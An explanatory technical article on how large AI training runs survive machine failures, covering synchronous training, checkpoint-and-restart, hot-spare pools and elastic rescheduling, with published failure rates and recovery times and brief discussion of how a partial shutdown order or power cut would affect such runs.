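# Fault-tolerant and elastic AI training: runs that continue after losing machines or sites, and what a partial shutdown would do to them

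## Why one failed machine can stop a whole training run

Fault-tolerant training lets the training of a large AI model continue when some of the computers doing it break down. Training means adjusting the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts its training data well. One such job, called a training run, can occupy thousands of GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, for weeks or months. The GPUs are mounted in servers, also called nodes, usually eight to a server. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, and by 2026 its engineers were reporting tests on about 100,000. At that size, components fail many times a day.

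The same engineering matters to governments because an order to stop training, or a power cut, may affect only some of a run's machines or sites. The effect of such a partial shutdown depends on how the run handles missing machines. In synchronous training, the simplest design and the one most large runs use, losing a single chip stops all the others.

### One step of synchronous training

A training run repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times. At the start of each step, the GPUs read a batch of training data, mostly text split into word fragments called tokens. In the forward pass, they feed the batch through the model's layers in order, and the last layer predicts each next token. A formula compares the predictions with the real tokens and calculates a single number for the error, called the loss. In the backward pass, the GPUs work through the layers in reverse and calculate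 how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Together, these values are called the gradient. An optimizer, the rule for updating the model, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

No single GPU could process a whole batch in reasonable time, so groups of GPUs each take a share of it and pool their gradients before the update. In its simplest form the update is

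w_new = w_old − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

where w stands for the parameters, g₁ to g_K are the gradients that the K groups computed from their own shares, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the move. Every group needs the full sum. A group that updated its copy of the model with a partial sum would end the step with different parameters from the rest, and the copies would drift apart. Synchronous training prevents this with a strict rule: every chip must finish each step before any can start the next. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, a paper from Meta, give about 20 seconds for a normal step at that scale, which works out at more than 4,000 steps a day.

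The GPUs compute the sum with an all-reduce. This is a collective operation, meaning that every GPU in the group must take part, and most operators run it with NCCL, Nvidia's communication library. One widely used method arranges N GPUs in a ring. Each GPU cuts its gradient into N pieces and passes one piece to its right-hand neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After N − 1 hops each GPU holds one finished piece of the total, and another N − 1 hops carry the finished pieces to every GPU. Each piece has to pass through every GPU, so if one drops out, no piece can be completed.

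### How engineers split a model across chips

Chips depend on each other for more than the gradient sum. A large model does not fit in the memory of one GPU, so engineers combine several ways of dividing it across GPUs.

In data parallelism, several copies of the model train on different data and exchange gradients as described above. Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices inside each layer, so that a few GPUs each do part of every multiplication and combine their partial results many times within a step. Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. One group of GPUs holds the first few layers, the next group holds the following few, and each passes its output forward and later receives gradients back. Sharding spreads the stored numbers of one copy over many GPUs, which send each other the pieces when they need them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan,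 Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common form called ZeRO, which can shard the optimizer's records, the gradients and finally the parameters. The optimizer's records are worth sharding because they are large. According to the same paper, the popular Adam optimizer needs about six times as much memory as the model's weights.

In one ByteDance test, a model with 256 billion parameters ran on 16,384 GPUs. Each GPU belonged at the same time to a tensor-parallel group of 8, a pipeline of 16 stages and a data-parallel group of 128. One complete copy of the model therefore occupied 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs, and the run held 128 copies.

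### What a missing chip does

If one of those 16,384 GPUs fails in the middle of a step, its seven tensor partners stall almost at once, inside the layer they were computing. The next stage of the pipeline receives no input. The other 127 copies of the model can finish their forward and backward passes, but they then stall at the gradient exchange, where some of their GPUs need gradients from the failed one. The whole cluster is idle in well under a minute.

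Wan and colleagues describe a real hang of this kind, in which one stalled machine left 15 others waiting. The stalled machine, number 15, was at the end of a pipeline. Machines 12, 13 and 14, in the same pipeline, were stuck sending and receiving data, while machines 0 to 11 had gone on to a gradient exchange that could not complete.

The remaining 16,383 GPUs cannot simply continue, for two reasons. First, the communication library fixes the membership of each group when the job starts and normally provides no way to change it later, so the GPUs cannot leave the failed one out of their sums. Second, the data on the failed GPU is lost. Under tensor, pipeline or sharded parallelism, that data includes a slice of the model that no other GPU in the same copy of the model held, and sometimes a slice of the optimizer's records that no other GPU in the run held.

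When a machine fails, the system doesn't identify it, and the healthy GPUs wait until a timer expires. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, an eleven-month study of two Meta clusters, point out that the GPU reporting a timeout is often working properly, and that the fault lies with another GPU that never began the operation. Wan and colleagues put the usual NCCL timeout at 30 or 60 minutes, during which a hung job writes no logs. Meta therefore built a tool that traces which GPU is waiting for which. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by injecting about 1,500 faults, and it identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases.

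A machine can slow or corrupt a run without failing outright. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operating record of 63 eight-GPU nodes in a production cluster, describes nodes that kept working but too slowly. Because all nodes synchronize at every step, the rest must wait for the slowest one. Silent data corruption is worse, because a faulty chip returns wrong numbers without any error message and the gradient sum then spreads them into every copy of the model. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults.

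### The ordinary remedy

A training run periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to resume (the parameters, the optimizer's records and the position in the training data). When a node fails, the operator's software stops the job on all machines, then finds and replaces the faulty node, often with one from a standby pool. It then restarts the training program on every machine, loads the last checkpoint and reconnects every GPU to its groups. The run repeats any steps it had done since that checkpoint.

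*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 60 nodes (480 GPUs), with four more nodes in reserve. Hardware problems occurred almost every week. A single GPU failure meant restarting the entire job, so each time the developers replaced the affected node and relaunched from the latest checkpoint. This method works well at that scale.

Recovery takes longer when people have to do it by hand. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training platform on Microsoft's Azure cloud that ran large jobs on 1,440 to 2,048 accelerators. In March 2025, when operators handled every recovery manually, an interruption lasted 2.52 hours on average. By July, with automatic detection and restart, the average was under ten minutes. In *Leto*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2026) timed a recovery on 64 GPUs that still took 88 seconds, even with the checkpoint held in the memory of other machines and a replacement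 partly started in advance. The remaining set-up and loading took 35 seconds, and repeating lost work took 53.

When a hardware failure, a shutdown order or a power cut removes a few machines, a synchronous run stops everywhere at once. Because the checkpoint survives, the operator can restart the run after assembling enough working machines and loading the saved state.

### Goodput, and Meta's record on 32,000 GPUs

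Goodput is the share of time or capacity that a run spends on useful training. If failures come every M minutes on average and each one stops the run for R minutes, goodput is (M − R) / M. Meta calls its version effective training time. Kokolis and colleagues use "goodput" only for a whole cluster and "effective training time ratio" for a single job. Within a job's scheduled time, they count writing checkpoints, restarting, and redoing the steps since the last checkpoint as waste. Time spent queueing for machines also lowers their ratio.

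Salpekar and colleagues report that a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and still reached 95% to 97% effective training time. At eight GPUs per server, the job used 4,000 servers, so it was interrupted 9.2 times a day, or once every 2.6 hours. The 3% to 5% loss works out to roughly five to eight minutes per interruption, which checkpoint-and-restart can handle.

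The causes were spread widely:

| Cause of interruption | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory on the GPU | 22.9% |
| Devices on the PCIe bus (GPUs, storage drives) | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts in NCCL | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 7.1% |
| Host maintenance | 6.2% |
| Operating-system kernel faults | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 5.5% |
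| Network switches and cables | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 4.4% |
| Everything else | 2.9% |

Meta attributes 78% of the interruptions to hardware. The rows that name a physical component add up to only about 60%, so the 78% must also include some of the timeouts, reboots or corruption cases. The paper does not give the grouping. Engineers traced the 37 numerical cases to just seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. The list also includes host maintenance. A server that technicians take offline on purpose interrupts a synchronous run in the same way as one with broken memory.

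### Why the remedy fails at 100,000 GPUs

M shrinks as machines are added. If servers fail independently at a steady rate, doubling their number halves the average time to the next failure. Kokolis and colleagues checked this against real jobs on up to about 4,000 GPUs and found that it held well for the larger ones. On average, an 8-GPU job ran 47.7 days between failures and a 1,024-GPU job ran 7.9 hours. Large runs fail often even when each part is reliable. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link lasts five years on average, or about 43,800 hours, the first failure among 100,000 links should come after 0.44 hours, or 26 minutes.

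R grows at the same time. Salpekar and colleagues timed the parts of a synchronous recovery at several scales, up to 98,000 GPUs:

- Finding replacement hardware took up to five minutes when the system handed all GPUs back to Meta's internal cloud and asked for a fresh set. Keeping a few on standby removed most of that.
- Setting up the NCCL connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The number of GPUs had grown about sixfold and the set-up time nearly twelvefold, even though Meta had already modified the library to start faster.
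- Starting the software, checking the machines' health and loading the checkpoint took about as long at every scale.
- The first training step after a restart took several minutes, against 20 seconds for an ordinary one, because the program has to compile code and refill its data buffers.

Together these came to as much as 10 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, though the individual values are noisy because Meta could run each measurement only once. The paper puts the failure rate at that scale at one every 18 minutes. Its central figure, the share of time left for training, is therefore (18 − 10) / 18 = 44%. By this estimate, more than half of the cluster's capacity would be wasted.

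At Meta's recorded rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 eight-GPU servers would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes rather than every 18. With a 10-minute recovery, goodput would then be 80%. In one place the paper presents the 18 minutes as an estimate from its authors' studies, and in another as production data. It does not reconcile either with the 32,000-GPU rate.

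Failure rates from other runs and clusters help show which number is more accurate. Most operators publish counts, not rates, so the table converts them to a common measure and scales each to 12,500 servers, assuming the rate per server stays the same. The Llama 3 row uses the count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days given in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

| Run or cluster | Failures per 1,000 servers a day | Time between failures at 12,500 servers | Goodput with a 10-minute recovery |
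|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, dense model, 9,600 GPUs, three months (Wan and colleagues) | 1.4 | 80 min | 88% |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 2.3 | 50 min | 80% |
| Meta research cluster RSC-2, 8,000 GPUs (Kokolis and colleagues) | 2.3 | 49 min | 80% |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model, 9,600 GPUs, one month (Wan and colleagues) | 2.6 | 44 min | 77% |
| Meta, Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs (*The Ghost in the Datacenter*) | 3.8 | 30 min | 67% |
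| Solar Open training cluster, 504 GPUs (Lablup) | 4.9 | 24 min | 57% |
| Meta research cluster RSC-1, 16,000 GPUs (Kokolis and colleagues) | 6.5 | 18 min | 44% |

These rows do not count quite the same thing. The ByteDance figures exclude restarts that engineers chose to make but include failures caused by faulty code. Lablup's rate is based on only 17 events in 55 days, some of them slowdowns. The RSC clusters used an older GPU, the A100, and RSC-1's rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 within one year as driver bugs and bad network links came and went.

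The last row nearly matches Meta's 18 minutes. The estimate may have come from RSC-1, though neither paper links the two and the match could be chance. Either way, 18 minutes is at the pessimistic end of the published range, and 44% is better read as a bad case than as the expected result for every cluster of that size. Plain checkpoint-and-restart is still wasteful at 80% goodput, where the run loses the equivalent of 20,000 GPUs.

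Two further features of the 44% figure pull in opposite directions. Ten minutes is the longest recovery Meta reports, and the calculation charges it to every failure. On the other side, the recovery breakdown contains no time for repeating lost work, which can be the larger cost. Kokolis and colleagues give an approximate formula for long jobs that includes it:

goodput ≈ (1 − N·r·(u + Δ/2)) / (1 + w/Δ)

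Here N is the number of nodes, r the failures per node per day, u the restart time, Δ the interval between checkpoints and w the time to write one, with all times in days. The formula uses Δ/2 because a failure lands, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. It holds only while u + Δ/2 is much shorter than the time between failures. Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes as a typical interval for checkpoints in remote storage. With that interval and a 10-minute restart, u + Δ/2 is 25 minutes, longer than an 18-minute gap between failures. If failures arrive at random at that rate, the chance of 30 minutes without one is e^(−30/18), or about 19%, so the run would mostly retrain the same steps.

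More frequent checkpoints solve that part of the problem. ByteDance's system saves the state after every step to the machines' own memory and local disks, so a failure loses little more than the step in progress. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, this slowed training by less than 0.9%. The restart time u is harder to remove, because every GPU still has to stop, reconnect and go through a slow first step. After much work on those stages, Salpekar and colleagues concluded that they were unlikely to keep recovery time stable as clusters grew further.

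## Hot spares: replacing failed machines from a reserve

Operators shorten restarts by keeping hot spares, which are working machines that sit idle until one in the run fails. With a spare ready, they don't have to look for a replacement while thousands of GPUs wait. Spares don't shorten the other stages of recovery, which at large scale take longer than finding a machine.

### Steps of a replacement

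Recovery starts when a program notices the fault. The communication library's timer is slow to detect one. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the timer's default at ten minutes, though some operators set it longer. ByteDance's software checks the hardware directly at short intervals and, according to Wan and colleagues, detects an operating-system crash in 2 seconds, a lost GPU in 10 and a dead network card in 30. Other systems rely on heartbeats, short messages that each training process sends to show that it is still running. In the launcher that Nvidia's *Usage guide* documents, a monitor kills any process whose heartbeats stop.

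The software then has to remove the faulty machine from the job, which is easy when a GPU disappears but hard when the job hangs. If ByteDance's software can trace a hang only to one pipeline, it saves time by evicting every machine in that pipeline, typically eight, although usually only one or two are at fault. For network alarms, however, it waits for repeated alerts, such as two within five minutes, because many links recover by themselves.

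Some failures can be fixed without a spare machine. In 19 large ByteDance jobs, 22.7% of failures went away when the software restarted training on the same machines. Kim and colleagues designed their system for these cases. A separate process on each machine keeps the model's state in memory, and if the training process crashes, a standby process attaches to that state and takes over. On clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs, their system recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpointing systems they tested. When the hardware itself is broken, it falls back on ordinary checkpoints.

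When a machine fails, a spare takes over its position in the job, with the same slice of the model and the same place in every communication group. The spare needs the current values of that slice, and the other GPUs must rebuild their connections to include it. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without ending the job. The software intercepts the error before the cluster's job manager can shut everything down, and pauses the surviving machines between two steps. It then attaches the spare, rebuilds the groups, fills in the missing state and continues from the last completed step. A separate coordinator process tracks which machines belong to the run. The paper leaves making the coordinator more fault-tolerant to future work.

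### Cold and warm replacement

In a cold replacement, the job returns all its machines and asks the cluster for a new set. At Meta, this allocation alone took up to five minutes. According to Zhao and colleagues, each new machine then takes minutes to download the software image, seconds to start it, and minutes more to install further packages. At ByteDance, requeuing and restarting a whole job took 454 seconds with 128 machines and 768 seconds with 1,024. On a crowded public supercomputer the wait can be much longer, because the job queues behind other users.

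A warm replacement comes from machines that the operator has already reserved and prepared. ByteDance tests each standby machine, installs the software and puts it into a low-power sleep. The training program on the standby is already loaded and pauses at a fixed point in its code, where it regularly checks with the controller whether to join. In tests that simulated machine evictions, this method cut the average time to get a job running again by a factor of up to 10.87 compared with requeueing.

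Intel's engineers use a simpler version on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained models on 256 nodes and tested scaling up to 1,024. They launch each run with some extra "buffer nodes". In a hard failure, such as an operating-system error or a node that stops responding over the network, the run exits at once, and the software automatically restarts it with a buffer node in place of the failed one.

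Soft failures are more dangerous because the node keeps running and produces NaN values ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation), which the gradient exchange would spread to the whole model and its checkpoints. Each GPU therefore checks its own loss and gradients for NaNs. If one appears, the software marks the node, stops the run and relaunches it with a buffer node. Aurora's runs also alternate between two checkpoint files, so a crash during a write to one leaves the other intact. Vooturi and colleagues report no recovery times. Both kinds of failure lead to a full restart, so the buffer nodes save only the time it would take to find a replacement.

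Nvidia's launcher works in much the same way. In one example from its documentation, an operator requests eight nodes for a job that needs six, and the last two become hot spares. The launcher does not control the cluster's scheduler, so it can draw only on spares that the operator included in the original request. Some systems link several nodes through a fast GPU network and train better if the job uses them in blocks. If the operator sets a block size of four, a group with only three working nodes cannot be used, even as spares.

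### Restoring state from the memory of other machines

A checkpoint in shared storage is slow to load and may be half an hour old, so several newer systems keep a fresh backup in the main memory of other machines in the run. This backup needs to include each GPU's slice of the sharded optimizer state, because no other GPU holds it. The parameters don't need a backup, since a spare can fetch them from another copy of the model.

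In PHOENIX, every machine copies its state from the GPUs to its own main memory during each step. It then sends the optimizer slice to the machine that holds the same position in another copy of the model. Both transfers run while the GPUs compute. The software alternates between two buffers, so a failure during a transfer leaves the previous backup complete. On 8 to 64 nodes, step times with and without the backups differed by at most slightly more than 1%. Zhao and colleagues report that training four different models on a server with eight GPUs and a 200-gigabit link used only 1% to 3% of the network's capacity on average, which leaves room for this traffic.

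Amazon sells a cloud service built on a similar idea. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports checkpointless training* (2025) describes software that swaps out faulty nodes during the run and copies state from healthy accelerators. Amazon's own figures for goodput are inconsistent. The announcement gives "upwards of 95%" on thousands of accelerators, but a company blog post, Viswanathan's *Checkpointless training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, gives "up to 95%", which makes 95% a maximum rather than a minimum.

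| Source | Where measured | Recovery | Recovery by the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 32 to 512 GPUs | 17 to 30 s | 150 s |
| Zhao and colleagues | 128 GPUs | 29 s | about 1,000 s |
| Wan and colleagues, GPU software errors | Production jobs on 9,600 GPUs | 93 s on average | 518 s |
| Viswanathan | Amazon's "production-scale" tests | under 2 min | 15 to 30 min or more |

The studies compare their results against different older methods. Xie and colleagues use a restart from a checkpoint, while ByteDance's 518 seconds is the time stress tests needed to find the faulty machine. The fastest results also come from small clusters. In the PHOENIX tests, recovery time rose from 17 to 30 seconds as the cluster grew, almost entirely because rebuilding connections took longer. The time to restore state stayed nearly constant. Backups in memory spare a run from repeating old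 steps, but at Meta's scale of 98,000 GPUs, reconnecting would still take minutes unless the library also changed.

A backup in a neighbour's memory is useless if the neighbour fails too. Xie and colleagues estimate the risk for k backup copies as

P_loss ≤ D × p^(k+1)

where p is the chance that a given node fails during one step and D is the number of slices. They take p as one in a million, based on Meta's failure every 18 minutes, and D as 128. With one backup copy, the chance of losing some slice over a run of 100,000 steps is about 0.001%. This counts only 128 slices, although the failure rate comes from a cluster of about 12,500 servers. With one slice per server the result is about 0.1%, or one run in 800, which is still small.

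The formula assumes that machines fail independently, but machines behind the same network switch or power unit do not. Xie and colleagues recommend placing the copies under different switches. They assume, pessimistically, that each switch has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in any step, or one failure every 56 hours. Under that assumption, one backup copy leaves a 13% risk over the run, and two copies reduce it to about 0.001%. ByteDance's software may evict a whole pipeline at once, so the company stores a machine's backups outside that machine's own parallel groups.

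If every copy of a slice is gone, the run has to return to its last checkpoint in shared storage. In one PHOENIX test, those checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart, or nearly three hours of training. The run therefore loses a few hours of work, provided the operator still has enough machines to restart.

### How large the reserve must be

The reserve has to cover the machines that are out for repair at any moment. If each of N servers fails r times a day and a repair takes T days, an average of N × r × T servers are in repair. At the interruption rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a run of 12,500 servers loses about 29 a day if each interruption takes out one server, so with one-day repairs about 29 are out on average. If failures are independent, the number in repair follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare events. A pool of 29 would then run short more than 40% of the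 time, because failures bunch together by chance. The table gives the pool that would be large enough 99% of the time.

| Repair time | Average number in repair | Spares needed | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 29 | 42 | 0.3% |
| 3 days | 86 | 109 | 0.9% |
| 7 days | 201 | 235 | 1.9% |

Keeping a run of 100,000 GPUs at full size through ordinary failures therefore takes a reserve of 2% or less. ByteDance similarly models how many machines fail at the same time and sizes its pool for the 99th percentile, which gave 2 spares for 128 or 256 machines, 3 for 512 and 4 for 1,024. Its software refills the pool as machines leave it.

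If 22.7% of interruptions needed only a restart on the same machine, as in ByteDance's jobs, the one-day pool would shrink from 42 machines to 34. Evicting whole pipelines increases the number of spares needed. Evicting eight machines at once would use up a four-machine pool and leave the job four short, and the healthy machines among the eight may be unavailable for days while engineers test them.

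### When the reserve runs out

Even with spares available, a run usually halts during each replacement. Nvidia's launcher supports only one policy, restarting all workers if any one fails, and PHOENIX pauses every machine while it rebuilds the groups. At 29 replacements a day, a run would lose about 19 minutes of training daily if each swap took 40 seconds, and almost five hours if each took ten minutes.

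If a failure takes more machines than the pool holds, ByteDance's software requests the rest from the cluster, and training resumes only when all of them are ready. The company's tests included a network switch failure that removed 32 machines at once, eight times the number of spares kept for a 1,024-machine job. ByteDance assigned such events a 1% probability and did not keep spares to cover them.

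A reserve this small could not replace a lost building. Salpekar and colleagues write that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several data-centre buildings. If 12,500 servers were split evenly among four buildings, losing one would remove 3,125 servers, 74 times the 42 spares in the example. To stay at full size, the operator would need another building's worth of idle servers, which is 25% more hardware instead of 0.3%.

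After a shutdown order or a power cut, the operator can also restart at full size within minutes if fewer machines were lost than the pool holds and the spares are still running. The pool is far too small to replace a whole building, so losing one stops the run until the operator finds thousands of machines elsewhere or reorganises the job to fit those that remain.

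## Elastic rescheduling: carrying on with fewer machines

An elastic training job can change the number of machines it uses while it runs. If a machine fails and no spare is free, the software reconfigures the job for the remaining machines, and training continues more slowly until replacements arrive. Much of the early work aimed to save money by using "spot" or preemptible capacity, which is idle machines that cloud providers sell at a discount on condition that they can take them back at any time (called preemption). These machines were of little use for large synchronous runs until the software could keep training as the cluster shrank.

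Many operators still do not shrink their jobs. On the cluster that Lablup describes, for example, the software replaces a faulty node and restarts the job. *Unicron* (2024) estimates that a restart alone fixes about 73% of failures, compared with 22.7% in the ByteDance jobs, so the share seems to vary a lot between clusters.

### Rebuilding a job at a smaller size

The surviving machines must first agree on which machines remain. As in a hot-spare replacement, a coordinator pauses training between two steps and the survivors rebuild their communication groups, but no new machine joins. *ELASWAVE* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Huawei and several Chinese universities that keeps working connections and changes only the links next to the missing machine. In groups of 8 to 64 chips, this took 0.15 to 0.37 seconds, compared with 12 to 16 seconds for rebuilding every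 group.

Planning software then chooses a new layout, meaning how many copies of the model to run, how many pipeline stages each copy has and which layers each stage holds. Most systems don't change the tensor parallelism. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chameleon*, explain that tensor partners exchange data too often and too finely for software to isolate one easily. If one chip in a tensor group of eight fails, the job usually stops using all eight.

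The survivors then need the model state that the new layout assigns to them. ElasWave, like PHOENIX, backs up the optimizer's slices in the main memory of other machines, but it sends less data to keep the backups current. Each machine sends its neighbour only its gradients, which are at most a quarter of the size of the slices, and the neighbour's CPU repeats the update on the backup. This reduced throughput by less than 0.7%. After a failure, the software checks that every slice survives, works out which pieces each machine needs, and copies them directly between machines.

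The remaining machines can also take over the missing machine's share of the training data. Suppose three copies of the model each process a micro-batch of two examples. If one copy drops out, the other two can take three examples each, which keeps the total at six. The optimizer receives the same gradient as before, so the learning rate can stay the same, but every step takes longer and uses more memory. Alternatively, each machine can keep its original share, which makes the whole batch smaller. The gradient then becomes noisier, and engineers often lower the learning rate to compensate.

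If the copies end up with different amounts of data, a plain average of their gradients would give some examples more weight than others. The software corrects this by weighting each gradient by its number of examples:

g = (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ + … + n_K g_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

Some training methods randomly switch off parts of the network, so an example that moves to another machine would be processed with different parts switched off. To prevent this, ElasWave moves the state of the random-number generators along with the data. Kang and colleagues tested this by shrinking a job from eight chips to seven while it adapted a 7-billion-parameter model to a new dataset. The loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by 0.2% on average without the transfer and by 0.045% with it. Some difference always remains because computers round their results and the machines now add the numbers in a different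 order.

### A four-stage pipeline loses a node

Take a model with 24 layers on four nodes, each of which holds six layers and forms one stage of a pipeline. Each step processes 32 micro-batches. The first micro-batch must pass through all four stages before the last node has anything to do, so a step lasts 4 + 32 − 1 = 35 slots, where a slot is the time one stage needs for one micro-batch. If one layer takes one unit of time per micro-batch, a slot lasts 6 units and a step 210. This is Zhou and colleagues' formula for a regular pipeline:

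step time = (stages + micro-batches − 1) × time per stage

Now suppose node 3, which holds layers 13 to 18, fails. The software spreads the 24 layers over the remaining three nodes, eight to each. Node 1 keeps its six layers and receives layers 7 and 8 from node 2. Node 2 keeps layers 9 to 12 and loads 13 to 16 from a backup, and node 4 loads layers 17 and 18. A slot now lasts 8 units and a step lasts (3 + 32 − 1) × 8 = 272 units. The job runs at 210 / 272 = 77% of its old speed with 75% of its nodes. Speed falls by slightly less than the number of nodes because a shorter pipeline spends less time filling and emptying.

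Real runs have many pipelines, so the software has more choices. Suppose the job has three such pipelines on 12 nodes, with 96 micro-batches in total, and one node fails.

| Response | Micro-batches per pipeline | Step time | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (no failure) | 32, 32, 32 | 210 | 100% |
| Drop the whole damaged pipeline | 48, 48 | 306 | 69% |
| Give the failed node's work to the same stage in the other two pipelines | 32, 32, 32 | 306 | 69% |
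| Rebuild as pipelines of 4, 4 and 3 nodes | 35, 35, 26 | 228 | 92% |

Dropping the pipeline leaves three healthy nodes idle. The second option keeps them in use, but two nodes must do the work of three at the damaged stage, and the other nodes wait for them. Rebuilding uses all 11 remaining nodes and gives the three-node pipeline fewer micro-batches, so that it finishes at about the same time as the others. These figures ignore communication time, which uneven pipelines increase.

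### From Horovod to ReCycle

Engineers began with the easiest case, in which every worker holds a complete copy of the model. Horovod, a library that Uber released in 2017, gained an elastic mode in 2020. Workers regularly saved their state in memory, and after a failure the survivors returned to the last save, formed a new communication ring and continued. TorchElastic brought a similar ability to PyTorch, the most widely used training software. The operator sets a minimum and maximum number of machines, and whenever the membership changes, all the worker processes restart with new positions. Neither tool can redivide a model that is split across machines, because both were designed for workers that hold complete copies.

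Varuna, which Microsoft researchers published in 2022, extended the idea to pipelines on preemptible machines. It saved checkpoints continuously. When the number of machines changed, it chose a new pipeline depth and number of copies, then restarted from the last checkpoint. According to Zhou and colleagues, Varuna needs pipelines of equal length, so with the 11 nodes in the example above, it could use at most ten in any layout with more than one pipeline.

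Bamboo (2023) avoided the restart by doing some of the work twice. Each node also holds the layers of the next node in the pipeline and runs their calculations while it would otherwise be idle. If the next node disappears, its predecessor can take over immediately. However, Zhou and colleagues estimate that this nearly doubles computation and memory use, even when nothing fails.

Oobleck, also from 2023, prepares for failures before the run starts by precomputing pipeline templates, which are efficient ways of dividing the model over different numbers of nodes. Several pipelines run side by side and can differ in length. When one loses a node, it switches to a shorter template and copies the missing layers from another pipeline. The three-pipeline rebuild in the example works this way. The weak point is the pause for copying and reconnecting, which wastes a lot of time when failures are frequent.

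ReCycle (2024) removes that pause. It keeps the layout and sends the failed node's micro-batches to the nodes at the same stage in other pipelines, which already hold the right parameters. It then tries to fit the extra work into the idle gaps that occur while pipelines fill and empty. In the example, each node idles for 3 of the 35 slots in a step, but rerouting adds 16 slots of work to the two nodes that receive it, so very little of it fits in the gaps. A second failure at another stage would reduce throughput to 52%, by Zhou and colleagues' formula. In tests by Kang and colleagues, ReCycle ran out of memory with a 34-billion-parameter model after three of 12 servers were lost.

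Hu, He and colleagues (2025) report independent measurements of Bamboo and Oobleck in *MeCeFO*. They ran the published code of both on 32 GPUs, alongside their own system, to train models from Meta's openly available LLaMA family. In the harshest scenario, a node failed every half hour and came back after two hours.

| System, training a 7-billion-parameter model | No failures (tokens per second) | Frequent failures | Drop |
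|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboo | 12,410 | 9,820 | 20.8% |
| Oobleck | 66,950 | 48,140 | 28.1% |
| MeCeFO | 111,120 | 106,470 | 4.2% |

Bamboo loses a smaller share than Oobleck but is far slower throughout. The first column is harder to interpret because Zhou and colleagues write that Oobleck doesn't slow training while all machines work, but Kang and colleagues write that it does. Hu and colleagues measured Oobleck at 60% of MeCeFO's speed without failures, but the three systems don't share code, so some of that difference may be unrelated to fault tolerance.

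### Chameleon, ElasWave and MeCeFO

The fast response to a failure often leaves the job slow afterwards, and the response that restores most of the speed takes longer to carry out. Chameleon, from Nanjing University and Huawei, decides between them at the moment of failure. For each option it estimates the average throughput until the next failure, which is

T × (D − s) / D

where T is the training speed after the change, D the time until the next failure and s the time that the change takes. Rerouting has an s close to zero and rebuilding has a higher T. In the example with 12 nodes, rebuilding at 92% beats rerouting at 69% if the next failure is at least 3.9 times as far away as the rebuild takes. For a one-minute rebuild that is about four minutes. Even at Meta's pessimistic rate of one failure every 18 minutes, rebuilding would win unless it took more than four and a half.

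Nobody knows D in advance, so Chameleon chooses a plan using its estimates of the step time and the switching time. While training is running normally, it prepares plans for the loss of one or several nodes. In simulation, searching for a plan took about one second for 256 chips and 40 seconds for 2,048. In an eight-chip test, the recovery itself took 8.2 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues summarise their results as a gap of less than 11% between training before and after a failure, on a cluster of 32 Ascend chips, which are Huawei's AI accelerators. That figure does not cover their largest test:

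| Chips before and after | Share of chips left | Share of throughput left |
|---|---|---|
| 8 → 7 | 87.5% | 96.2% |
| 16 → 15 | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| 32 → 24 | 75.0% | 74.4% |

In the 32-chip test, one fault removed a whole tensor group of eight chips, and throughput fell by more than a quarter. This is still a good result, because the remaining 24 chips could hardly do more than 75% of the work of 32. The eight-chip job kept a larger share of its speed than of its chips, probably because its new, shorter pipelines spent less time filling and emptying.

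Chameleon also had 1.23 times the average throughput of Oobleck and 1.36 times that of ReCycle, but only in a simulator where each chip had a 10% chance of failing every hour. That is roughly 3,000 times the per-chip failure rate of Meta's RSC-1 cluster. Frequent failures favour a system that adapts, so the gap would presumably be smaller on an ordinary cluster.

ElasWave responds in the same way when a machine fails, when it becomes too slow, and when a scheduler withdraws it for another job. Kang and colleagues call all three "elastic events". The software first divides the missing machine's data among its peers, so that training can resume at once. It then moves some layers from the overloaded stage to other stages. Because it can only move whole layers, a small imbalance usually remains, and it removes this by raising the clock speed of the chips in the slowest stage. Layer migration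 delivered 80% to 95% of the improvement over dividing the data alone.

Copying a layer to another machine normally stalls the job. ElasWave lets the old machine keep computing gradients for that layer until the new one has received it, then adds the two machines' gradients together. This and a simpler layout of the optimizer state cut migration time by 43% to 51% for a 34-billion-parameter model.

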